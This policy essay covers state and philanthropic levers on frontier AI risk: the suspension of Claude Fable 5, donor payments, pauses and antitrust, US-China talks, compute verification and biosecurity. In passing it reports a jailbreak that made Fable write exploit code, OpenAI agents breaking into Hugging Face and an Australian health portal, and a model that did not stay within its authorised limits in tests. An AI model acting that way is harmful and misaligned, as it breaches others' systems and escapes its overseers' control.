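Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The same day, it gave a small group of partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to keep both models from all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own foreign employees. The order did not cover American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone.

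Officials acted because of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said this made a cyber weapon usable. According to the account in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the order was a last resort.

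Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later tested eight other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them could produce the same exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if Haiku could produce the exploit, removing Fable took very little away from an attacker. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions another possible motive for the directive, a fear that a group linked to China might use the jailbreak to reach Mythos, but only anonymous sources support it.

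The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately notify a single company that an export needs a licence, with immediate effect. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in specified countries, including Russia and China, whereas the order applied to foreigners from every country. It is also unclear whether letting someone use Fable counts as an export, because the user receives only the model's answers and not the model itself.

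Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the authority is at least plausible, partly because some dangerous answers might themselves count as controlled technology. But he notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which it would have had little need to do if the controls already covered it. On 23 June another company, Legion Legaltech, challenged the order in court.

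Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after 19 days offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had made it a condition that Anthropic look for security risks, help write standards and report malicious activity.

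Anthropic refused a request and then obeyed an order within hours. OpenAI complied when the government asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and in late June it released the model only to a small set of approved customers, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable was still offline at the time, which presumably made the request harder to refuse. A foundation could have made the same request, but OpenAI would have had much less reason to agree.

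### Could donors buy the same restraint?

In principle, people could pay a company to stop endangering them. Ronald Coase, a British economist, set out the reasoning in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). Suppose a rancher's cattle destroy $100 of a neighbouring farmer's crops each year, and a fence would cost $60 a year. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, he will build the fence to save $40. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer can pay the rancher $60 to fence them in, and also save $40. As long as bargaining costs nothing and everyone knows who has which rights, the fence goes up either way, and the law affects only who pays for it.

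The release in the first section's example brings a company $20 million in profit and imposes an expected cost of $50 million on outsiders. If the outsiders paid the company any amount between those two to hold the model back, both sides would be better off. But the outsiders are everyone on Earth, and $50 million divided among eight billion people is less than a cent each, so nobody will organise a collection. Coase knew that bargaining is usually expensive, and thought the choice of legal rule mattered for that reason.

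A billionaire can remove this particular obstacle by paying on everyone's behalf. The price is a bigger problem. Expected private giving for AI safety in 2026 adds up to about $1.85 billion, with some money counted twice. Press reports in September put OpenAI's revenue at nearly $70 billion a year. At that rate the company takes in $1.85 billion in

1.85 ÷ 70 × 365 ≈ 9.6 days.

Every AI safety donor in the world, giving nothing to anything else, could therefore replace OpenAI's revenue for about ten days.

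That calculation overstates the price in one respect, because OpenAI could keep selling its existing models while it held back a new one. If a three-month delay cost it 10 percent of its sales over those months, the loss would be $1.75 billion, and covering it would still use up nearly the whole year's giving on one delay at one company. Any costs saved by the delay would lower the price somewhat, but investors who expect the company to win a race would want far more than the sales lost in one quarter.

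Buying influence through shares would be no cheaper. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) gives Anthropic's valuation in May as $965 billion, so the same $1.85 billion would buy about 0.2 percent of the company.

Even a donor rich enough to pay every leading company to stop training might buy very little time. Customers would still want better models, and a new company could serve them. The best open models are only months behind closed ones, so the donor might soon have to pay the next group of developers, some of them in countries where an American contract would be hard to enforce. The contracts could provide for inspections to check that the companies had stopped training, but a company that cheats may do so where the inspectors have no right to look.

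Worse, like the $20 million offer in the first section, the payments would give companies a reason to threaten harm. Something similar happened in Russia, where chemical plants could earn carbon credits under the Kyoto Protocol by destroying two powerful greenhouse gases they produced as waste. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss (2015) found in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* that the plants increased their output of waste gas to unprecedented levels once destroying it earned credits.

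A state can avoid most of the problems of paying developers not to release a model, because it can change who holds the right to decide on the release. If the law forbids a release until the developer has shown that it is safe, the developer gains nothing by threatening one, and newcomers are bound by the same rule from the start. The state also doesn't need to match the developer's revenue. The order that removed Fable 5 from the market cost the Treasury little more than the officials' time.

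### Prizes, lawsuits and insurance

Through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Jaan Tallinn is offering a prize of $5–20 million for starting inspections between frontier developers, in which companies help to inspect one another under independent supervision. The inspectors would look for risks that arise before a model's release, such as leaks from a laboratory or agents escaping from a test. Manifund reports that Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million, plus up to $5 million more at a rate of one dollar for every two from other funders, so the full $20 million depends on others giving $10 million. The prize has no deadline, and the fund will consider grants to help prepare an inspection.

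Engineers from a rival company know how such systems fail, and might quickly spot problems that a government inspector would miss. But OpenAI takes in $20 million in two and a half hours, so the prize money alone won't persuade it to show its systems to Anthropic. The companies already fear that independent evaluators will pass trade secrets to rivals, and some of these inspectors would work for a rival. The prize could help if engineers at two companies already want an inspection and need a budget and a respectable reason to give their superiors. If either company refuses, Tallinn can withhold the money but can't force an inspection.

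Lawsuits have more force because a court can order a company to pay or to stop. A business whose systems an AI agent has broken into can sue the developer, and a foundation can pay the lawyers. California's SB 243 also lets people sue the operator of a companion chatbot if a breach of the law's safety rules injures them. A private party starts these cases, but the state provides the judge and the means of collecting the money.

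But lawsuits mostly come after the harm, and a company can't pay out more than it has. If the release with a 1 percent chance of a $5 billion accident comes from a developer with $1 billion in assets, the developer's expected liability is $10 million rather than $50 million, because it can lose only what it has. That is less than the $20 million it expects to earn, so it will release the model even if it is certain to lose in court. Liability does nothing about an accident that disables the courts or kills the people who would have sued.

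Insurance could make AI developers pay for some of the risk before any harm occurs. An insurer facing a large claim has reason to demand safeguards before it sells a policy, and to charge a careless developer more. But in 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. They have few past losses on which to base premiums, and one faulty model could cause thousands of claims on the same day. A rich developer can also go without insurance unless the law requires it. The Price-Anderson Act requires American nuclear operators to carry insurance, and private insurers set many of the conditions in that industry.

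### Pledges and pauses

Companies sometimes pause development voluntarily. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. No donor could have paid for either decision, and no American law required them. These decisions are evidence that a developer will give up revenue when it is worried about its own model.

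But the developer also decides when there is no longer reason to worry. Anthropic, too, paused some risky training in the summer, yet it refused when officials asked it to withdraw Fable, because it judged the danger too small. It may well have been right, but an outsider who disagreed could not have overruled it without the power to issue an order.

Pledges about future pauses are weaker still. Anthropic once promised to stop development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped that promise when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is understandable, because a company that stops alone loses customers and researchers to rivals that may be less careful. But it also means the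 pledge would not hold in a close race, when a company would lose the most by pausing.

### When rivals want to slow down together

Suppose that two companies each have a model they would prefer to test for longer. Each company would lose an expected $1.5 billion from every release, whether its own or the other's, through accidents and lost public trust. A company that releases alone would also take $4 billion of business from the one that waits. Each company is therefore $2.5 billion better off releasing, whatever the other does, so both release and each ends up $3 billion worse off than if both had waited.

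An agreement to wait would save the two companies a combined $6 billion, so they would sign it without being paid. This is the cheapest of the bargains that Coase's argument suggests, but American law probably forbids it. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts condemn most agreements to hold back products with little further inquiry. The people responsible can go to prison, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

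A safety motive is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. A society of American engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that a trade association can't decide for itself that competition is too dangerous. AI companies that agreed to delay their models could expect that ruling to be cited against them. A donor who paid several of them to delay at the same time might also face a legal challenge, since a court could treat the separate contracts as one arrangement.

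Some cooperation is much safer than a joint pause. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Companies in many industries write technical standards like this one. Each developer remains free to release whatever it likes, a freedom that a joint pause would remove.

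Only a state can make the joint pause lawful. Congress could exempt it from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already lets officials approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. The Justice Department can also tell companies that it does not intend to sue them, which is quicker but leaves private plaintiffs free to sue. None of this would bind the European authorities, who enforce their own similar rules. A government could instead impose the pause on every developer, so that the companies would not need an agreement.

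Any antitrust exemption for cooperation on AI safety should be narrow, because rivals may use safety as an excuse to limit competition. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of using their joint research on pollution controls to delay the equipment instead of developing it. The two sides settled without a trial. AI companies could likewise agree on a "safety" standard that only they can afford to meet. That would be harder under an exemption that expires after a few months, covers only named models and requires an official to attend the companies' meetings. Private funders can pay lawyers to draft such an exemption, but it has no legal force until a legislature or an agency adopts it.

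### Strong powers, used badly or not at all

Only governments can order a model stopped, but that power is of little use if they stop the wrong ones. The American government's treatment of Fable gives some support to Tabarrok's general doubt about whether governments will manage AI risks well. CEPA, a think tank, notes that American and British officials had both reviewed the model before its release. The order then came within 24 hours of a corporate complaint, against a company that was already fighting the administration in court, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated it. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

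In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which was far more serious than a jailbreak that exposed a few minor flaws. The government's main public response to the summer's incidents was the White House accord of late September. In it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force.

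The United States thus used its strongest power in June but asked for promises in September, when the evidence was stronger. This was partly because an order about foreigners' access to a commercial product does not apply to a company running agents in its own internal test. Officials had used a law meant for another purpose in June because they had no law about dangerous models, and they still had none in September.

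The accord had advantages over a statute. The companies signed it within weeks, and it covers matters that Congress might have argued about for years, such as the duties of a board committee. The events of June may also have encouraged them to sign. But the accord let each company decide what its auditor would see, whereas a law could have set a minimum for all six. If a company breaks its promise, the government can only complain, ask the FTC whether the promise deceived anyone, or look for another power to borrow.

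A bad use of authority doesn't show that everyone would be safer without it. The error in June, if it was one, deprived users of a model for 19 days before the government reversed it. The harm from failing to stop a model that could disable a power grid might be irreversible. But mistaken orders also do lasting, less visible damage. Amazon's researchers reported a flaw and saw a partner's main product shut down three days after its launch. The next researchers who find a flaw may hesitate to tell an official, and a developer that expects arbitrary treatment has reason to reveal less about its own tests.

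Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein also thinks Congress should provide standards and a procedure. The EU has both, but its process is slower. In its first four months with the power to enforce its rules, it asked several rounds of questions. To combine the speed of the American order with some of the protections of the European process, a legislature could let officials suspend a model immediately but make the suspension lapse after two weeks unless they show a judge their evidence. Under that rule, the government would have had to show a court by June 26 what Fable could do that Haiku could not.

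## Agreements between states and ways to verify them

The laws in the previous section apply only to companies that do business where those laws are in force. If the United States suspended every dangerous model, a Chinese developer could keep training one, and each government can use the other's progress as a reason not to slow down. States can constrain one another in several ways, each of which requires at least one step that no private funder can take.

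### How one country can constrain another

A treaty binds a state because the state has consented to it. Only governments can sign one, and in the United States two-thirds of the senators present must approve it. With no world police force to compel them, states mostly comply because they expect the others to stop complying if they don't, so each wants a way to see what the others are doing.

A state can impose export controls without the other country's consent. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell China the best AI chips and the tools for making them. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the best Nvidia chip Chinese buyers could get with a licence in November 2026 was the H200, from the company's second tier. On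 16 November the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in other countries' data centres, where Chinese companies rent computing power. A foundation could pay investigators to trace smuggled chips, but only a state can refuse a licence, seize a shipment or prosecute the seller.

Export controls on chips slow a rival down but also give it a reason to make its own. Asia Times (2026) describes a Chinese consensus that more curbs will push the country's firms towards self-sufficiency. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, says that China is ordering few H200s while it builds its own chip industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind. Both views may be right, since a country might accept slower chips for some years to stop depending on a rival. Once it makes enough of its own chips, other countries lose their leverage and the sales records that help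 them estimate how many it has.

A country targeted by such rules can also retaliate. China threatened countermeasures against the November rules, and it had suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States only until later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Inspectors need the host government's permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, works under agreements with each state. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002 and announced the next month that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

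Intelligence agencies can monitor another state's activities without its permission. Anyone can buy satellite pictures of a data centre's cooling equipment, but intercepting messages and recruiting spies are jobs for a state. A treaty can protect some of this work. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites and other technical means they used to check on each other.

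Governments can punish a breach with sanctions. They can freeze a foreign company's assets, forbid their own banks to deal with the company, and threaten foreign banks that keep dealing with it. A rich donor can sell shares in the company and criticise it.

### A limit on training runs, from talks to breach

Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody may use more than 10^27 arithmetic operations to train a model unless both governments approve. Assume that one chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second. A run at the limit then takes

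10^27 ÷ 10^15 = 10^12 chip-seconds,

which is 116 days on 100,000 chips, or almost 32 years on 1,000. At 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 100,000 chips draw 200 megawatts. A site that size is hard to hide, which is why most proposals for verification start with the chips.

Negotiators of a treaty that limits the computing used to train a model first have to decide which stages of training count. If the limit covers only the first stage, a developer can stop just below it and then improve the model through reinforcement learning. The limit also has to fall over time. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, after two years a training run at an unchanged limit would produce a model that would have needed nine times as much computing when the treaty began.

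Private groups can work through these definitions in advance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published a draft agreement in November 2025 that combines limits on training with chip tracking. But only governments can decide what to offer the other side in return for its consent, and they may offer concessions on tariffs or minerals rather than on AI.

After signing an agreement, each state declares its large data centres, the chips in them and the training runs it expects. To do this, it first needs a domestic law that makes companies report these things. Private researchers can look for gaps in the declarations. Epoch AI, for instance, already estimates the size of large data centres from satellite pictures and public records, but it can't demand a foreign company's delivery records or walk through the building to count the chips.

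Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how inspectors could check what the declared chips are doing. Each chip occasionally saves a record of the model it is training. The developer keeps a full account of the run, including the data and settings. Inspectors collect the records from a random sample of chips, then use the developer's account to repeat short stretches of the training and see whether the results match the records.

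The sample can be small. If an illegal run uses 100,000 of a country's one million declared chips, the chance that 44 chips picked at random include at least one of them is

1 − 0.9^44 ≈ 99 percent.

Inspecting a sample of declared chips cannot reveal a training run on undeclared ones, so inspectors have to track chips from the factory onwards. This is feasible for new chips because very few companies make the most advanced ones, but many are already in use and some have been smuggled.

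Suppose satellites show an undeclared site drawing 200 megawatts, and the host government refuses an inspection. If the treaty allows 30 days for consultation and 60 for an appeal, only 26 of the run's 116 days remain for a response, even if the satellites spotted the site on the first day. The other state could stop chip sales, impose sanctions or resume its own large runs. The IAEA can report violators to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China both have a veto there. An agreement between them would therefore depend mostly on each side's threat to leave it. Private groups can publish evidence of a breach, which makes it harder to deny, but they can't carry out any of these responses.

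### How ready the checks are

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Much of the technology does not exist yet or is untested against a determined opponent.

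Several imperfect methods can give good protection together. Three methods that each catch half of all cheating would together catch 87.5 percent if their failures were unrelated. But a state that controls the building may be able to defeat all three at once.

Checks on a chip's location are closer to practical use. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. Such software can help show that a chip sold to Malaysia is still there, but it does not show what the chip is computing, and a smuggler has no reason to install it.

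Prototypes of verification hardware are a good use of private money. A chipmaker can't sell many monitoring devices until a treaty requires them, so it has little reason to develop one. Both countries also have to trust the device. A public design that American and Chinese engineers have each tried to break is easier to trust than one from either country's intelligence agency. Manifund lists hardware-level controls among Jaan Tallinn's funding priorities.

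A private group once installed treaty-monitoring equipment before the governments had agreed on a treaty. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. The Reagan administration was arguing that nobody could adequately verify a test ban. The project showed that Soviet officials would accept American instruments deep inside their country. But when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987, it required the scientists to switch the instruments off during its tests, and they had no treaty to appeal to.

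### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China are nowhere near agreeing to a limit on AI training. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to begin official talks on AI, the first under the Trump administration, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both countries were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs. Both sides also claimed "strategic stability", but *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compared their accounts and found that they meant different things by the phrase.

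In September, Trump and Xi established a dialogue on AI in Washington and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the dialogue is for exchanging "views on risks and benefits". Trump wants everyone to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He said Xi seemed to like the name, while China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

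An incident channel is much easier to agree on than a training limit because neither side gives up a model or a chip. But each government would first have to make its AI companies report serious incidents, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents are serious enough to tell each other about, and would probably need some dedicated technical staff. He thinks one likely reason to use the channel is an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Australia has already said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals.

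Private funders could pay for much of the groundwork for a channel through which governments tell each other about AI accidents, such as a common scale for rating the severity of accidents and exercises in which former officials practise using the channel. But private funders can't make a developer report an accident to its government, or make that government tell a rival. In the United States, requirements to report AI incidents come mostly from states such as California, which don't conduct foreign policy.

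On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could be valuable because the American testing centre would learn how its Chinese counterparts look for dangers without either side handing over a model. The new chip rules came six days later. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Xi called for AI to remain under human control at all times, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

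The next day Bessent announced an understanding on military AI, but gave two versions of it. One requires people to always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while the other says no "major military operation" may begin without a person. A drone that chose its own target would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise that people would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both promises are hard to verify, because a missile launch looks the same from outside whether a person or a program ordered it.

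Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's results may be close to the most the United States and China can agree on. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits that would keep it behind. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

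### Unofficial talks and an interim institution

Scientists can discuss limits that officials aren't ready to propose. The International Dialogues on AI Safety first brought leading Chinese and Western researchers together in Britain in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice in September 2024, they called for states, philanthropists and companies to pay into global funds for safety and verification research.

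The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records two one-year grants for the dialogues, $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The $450,000 total is about as much as one person can approve from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's budgets for urgent cases. The Astralis Foundation gave over $30 million to more than 15 grantees in the wider field in its first 18 months, according to Manifund, but only part of that supports cooperation with China and the rest of Asia.

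The Cold War gives some reason to expect results from such meetings. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, paid for a 1957 meeting of Western and Soviet scientists in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Historians credit the conferences that followed with helping to prepare the partial nuclear test ban of 1963, although the Cuban missile crisis the year before surely did more to persuade Kennedy and Khrushchev.

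Participants can't commit their governments. An American who negotiates a dispute with a foreign government without permission may break the Logan Act of 1799, though no court has ever convicted anyone under it. Chinese scientists probably have less freedom to depart from their government's views. Their signatures are therefore more informative, because a public statement they sign is probably one Beijing can tolerate.

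Harris and Deb (2024) made a more ambitious private proposal in *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*. They wanted donors to found a body immediately, before governments agreed on its design. It would help governments keep their AI laws from conflicting, gather technical and legal experts, and publish what it learned. The donors might later hand the institution to the United Nations.

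Harris and Deb cite two precedents. In 1997, when the United States was withholding more than $1 billion in UN dues, the media owner Ted Turner pledged $1 billion. He hoped to pay off the debt, but the money went to a new foundation that supports UN causes and gives UN officials a say in how the money is used. The Gates Foundation gave the World Health Organization $531 million in 2018–19, more than any donor except the United States.

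In both cases, though, states had already created the organisation and given it authority, and the donors only added money. A body founded by donors could train inspectors, test monitoring devices and draft reporting forms, but it would have no right to enter a data centre. If most of its money came from American fortunes, China might refuse to deal with it. Harris and Deb accept that philanthropic wealth is never apolitical and want limits on the funders' power.

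The UN General Assembly also closed part of the gap in August 2025, when it created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments. Neither carries out inspections, so the most useful version of the proposal today may be a laboratory where engineers from rival countries test verification equipment together.

### The uranium at Vinča

The Vinča Institute, near Belgrade in what was then Yugoslavia, held about 48 kilograms of uranium enriched to 80 percent, enough for two or three bombs. The Soviet Union had supplied it as fuel for a research reactor that had been idle since 1984. The United States, Russia and the IAEA wanted to move the uranium to Russia, where a plant would dilute it.

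Yugoslavia would not give up the fresh fuel without help with more than two tonnes of used fuel corroding in a storage pool at the institute. American non-proliferation money could pay to remove weapons-grade uranium, but not to clean up nuclear waste. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private organisation that Turner and the former senator Sam Nunn had founded the year before, promised up to $5 million for the used fuel, and Yugoslavia agreed.

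Before dawn on 22 August 2002, trucks took the fresh fuel to Belgrade airport while about 1,200 soldiers guarded the operation. An aircraft then flew it to Dimitrovgrad in Russia. Governments supplied the soldiers, the diplomacy and the destination. The used fuel did not leave until late 2010. Dealing with it cost more than $50 million, and governments paid most of that. NTI's gift covered a small part of the eventual cost, but it came when the American programme could not legally make the same offer.

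Similar gaps could appear in AI diplomacy. Suppose a Chinese laboratory will let foreign engineers test a monitoring device only if someone pays for the lost computing time. An American agency might have no authority to pay a Chinese company, but a foundation could pay once it had any licence that sanctions or export rules required.

Model weights and chips would be harder to remove than the uranium was. The uranium sat in one building and was of little use to its owner, and once the aircraft left, Yugoslavia no longer had it. A developer that hands over a model's weights can keep a copy. Chips can't be copied, but they earn money every day, so their owners would want far more than $5 million to give them up.

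### The nuclear fuel bank

A country with nuclear power stations can buy its fuel or enrich uranium itself. Other countries would rather it bought the fuel, because an enrichment plant can also make material for bombs. But a country that buys fuel may worry that its suppliers will cut it off for political reasons.

On 19 September 2006 NTI offered the IAEA $50 million, with Warren Buffett's backing, to help create a reserve of low-enriched uranium for a country in that position. The offer required the IAEA to approve the reserve and its member states to contribute another $100 million, or uranium of the same value, within two years.

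The United States gave almost $50 million, the European Union up to €25 million, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. Kuwait's pledge took the total past $100 million in March 2009, about six months after the original deadline, which NTI had extended. The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010 with 28 votes in favour, none against and six abstentions. Some developing countries feared that a guaranteed supply would be used to argue against their right to enrich uranium. Kazakhstan signed an agreement to host the bank in 2015, and the uranium arrived in late 2019. The bank can hold 90 tonnes of uranium, about enough to fill one large reactor.

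Buffett's conditions on his $50 million gave officials who liked the idea of a uranium reserve a deadline and a sum that their country's contribution would help release. If he had given the money unconditionally, governments could have left him to pay for a smaller reserve. Each private dollar brought in about two public ones. Private sponsorship may also have made the plan easier to accept, since a purely American proposal would have looked more like an attempt to stop others from enriching uranium. The reserve still depended on an agency with inspectors, a board that could approve it and a country willing to store the uranium.

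An AI version of the nuclear fuel bank might offer secure computing time to countries that accept limits on their own data centres. Donors could promise $50 million if governments added $100 million. But at $40,000 a chip, $150 million buys only 3,750 chips, less than 4 percent of the number in the training example, and leaves nothing for buildings or electricity. The fund would also have to keep buying new chips, because they become outdated within a few years, whereas uranium in a sealed cylinder stays useful for decades.

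The fuel bank took 13 years to go from offer to delivery, even though the IAEA had existed for 49 years when Buffett made his pledge. AI has no equivalent agency, so states would have to create a body that could accept the money before a donor could copy his terms.

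## Defending society against AI-enabled attacks and accidents

Even if states create such an agency, anyone who has already downloaded a dangerous open model can keep using it. Public defence still helps, because a repaired server resists an attack no matter who trained the model behind it. Much of this defence is useful even if no AI attack occurs, since ordinary criminals exploit the same software flaws and natural diseases spread through the same airports.

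### Watching for outbreaks and storing supplies

Nobody knows when an outbreak will start, so a surveillance programme has to run every week for years. Imagine a city of ten million people where a team tests nose swabs from 1,000 residents a week, using a method that recognises any new virus. It will typically find the first case when about one resident in 1,000 is infected, or 10,000 people. With 10,000 swabs a week, it will find the first case at about 1,000 infections. If infections double every week, the larger programme gives the city

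log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 weeks

of additional warning. At an assumed $50 a swab, the annual cost rises from $2.6 million to $26 million. Another tenfold increase would cost $260 million a year and buy only another 3.3 weeks.

A foundation could afford either of the first two programmes. SecureBio, the nonprofit that helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, already looks for unknown viruses in wastewater and nose swabs. But SecureBio can't quarantine a traveller or make a hospital share patient records, so its warnings are useful only if a health authority acts on them.

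Stockpiles cost more at the start and less afterwards. Reusable respirators for five million essential workers, at £25 each, would cost £125 million plus storage. Someone has to replace them when they wear out, and governments have a poor record of restocking. The US gave out about 85 million N95 masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic, and had only about 12 million in it when Covid-19 arrived. A foundation might have been more careful, but it could not have stopped governments from interfering with its stock. In March 2020, France requisitioned masks and Germany restricted their export.

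Some biological defences take so long to build that few private funders would consider them. Britain is spending £1 billion on a national biosecurity centre in Surrey to replace animal disease laboratories that auditors thought were at very high risk of failure. The centre should be operational in 2033–34, according to The Independent's *New biosecurity centre to tackle pandemics and animal disease gets £1bn funding*. That is seven years away, so a donor who expects advanced AI within three years has little reason to fund such a project.

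### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, a free programming language, runs on just under 70 percent of the websites whose server language is known. In August 2026, OpenAI and the security firm Calif independently told PHP's developers on the same day about two flaws that let an attacker take over a web server without a password, according to Geo News' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026). Calif's researchers had used GPT-5.6 Sol to help find them.

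Both flaws are errors in how PHP handles memory, according to Gulf News' *Websites across Europe taken down as PHP flaws spark alarm* (2026). In one, PHP runs out of memory while preparing the data for a request, then treats the unfinished data as valid when it cleans up. In the other, PHP keeps using data after releasing the memory that held it, and the next visitor's request can reach what is left.

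The developers kept the flaws secret for about two months while they prepared a fix, which they gave in advance to companies that distribute PHP. On 20 October Calif accidentally published a video of a working attack, as Hindustan Times' *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline* reports. PHP's volunteers released the fix the next day, but purported exploit code was already on GitHub.

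Several governments disconnected their own websites instead of waiting. The Netherlands switched off DigiD, which people use to log in to public services. French local government sites went offline at the national cybersecurity agency's request, and Denmark's municipal IT supplier shut down the platform that schools and parents use to communicate. In Britain, 32 government services went offline and the National Cyber Security Centre worked with OpenAI to contain the problem, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*. The US National Security Agency told organisations to install the fix or disconnect.

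Companies took similar steps. Geo News' *Critical PHP flaw ‘PHP2Shell' triggers global website shutdowns as fix goes live* (2026) reports that the Port of Rotterdam's website went offline. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, changed its rules to block new kinds of attack as they appeared, giving its customers some protection before they had installed the fix.

It is unclear how much damage attackers did. IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* (2026) reported that the security firm Patchstack said it had confirmed several cases of exploitation, but MercoPress' *Global alert over two critical PHP flaws forces government websites offline* (2026) reported attempts and no confirmed successes. Belgium's foreign ministry took its websites down even though the national cybersecurity centre had recorded no attacks on Belgian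 sites.

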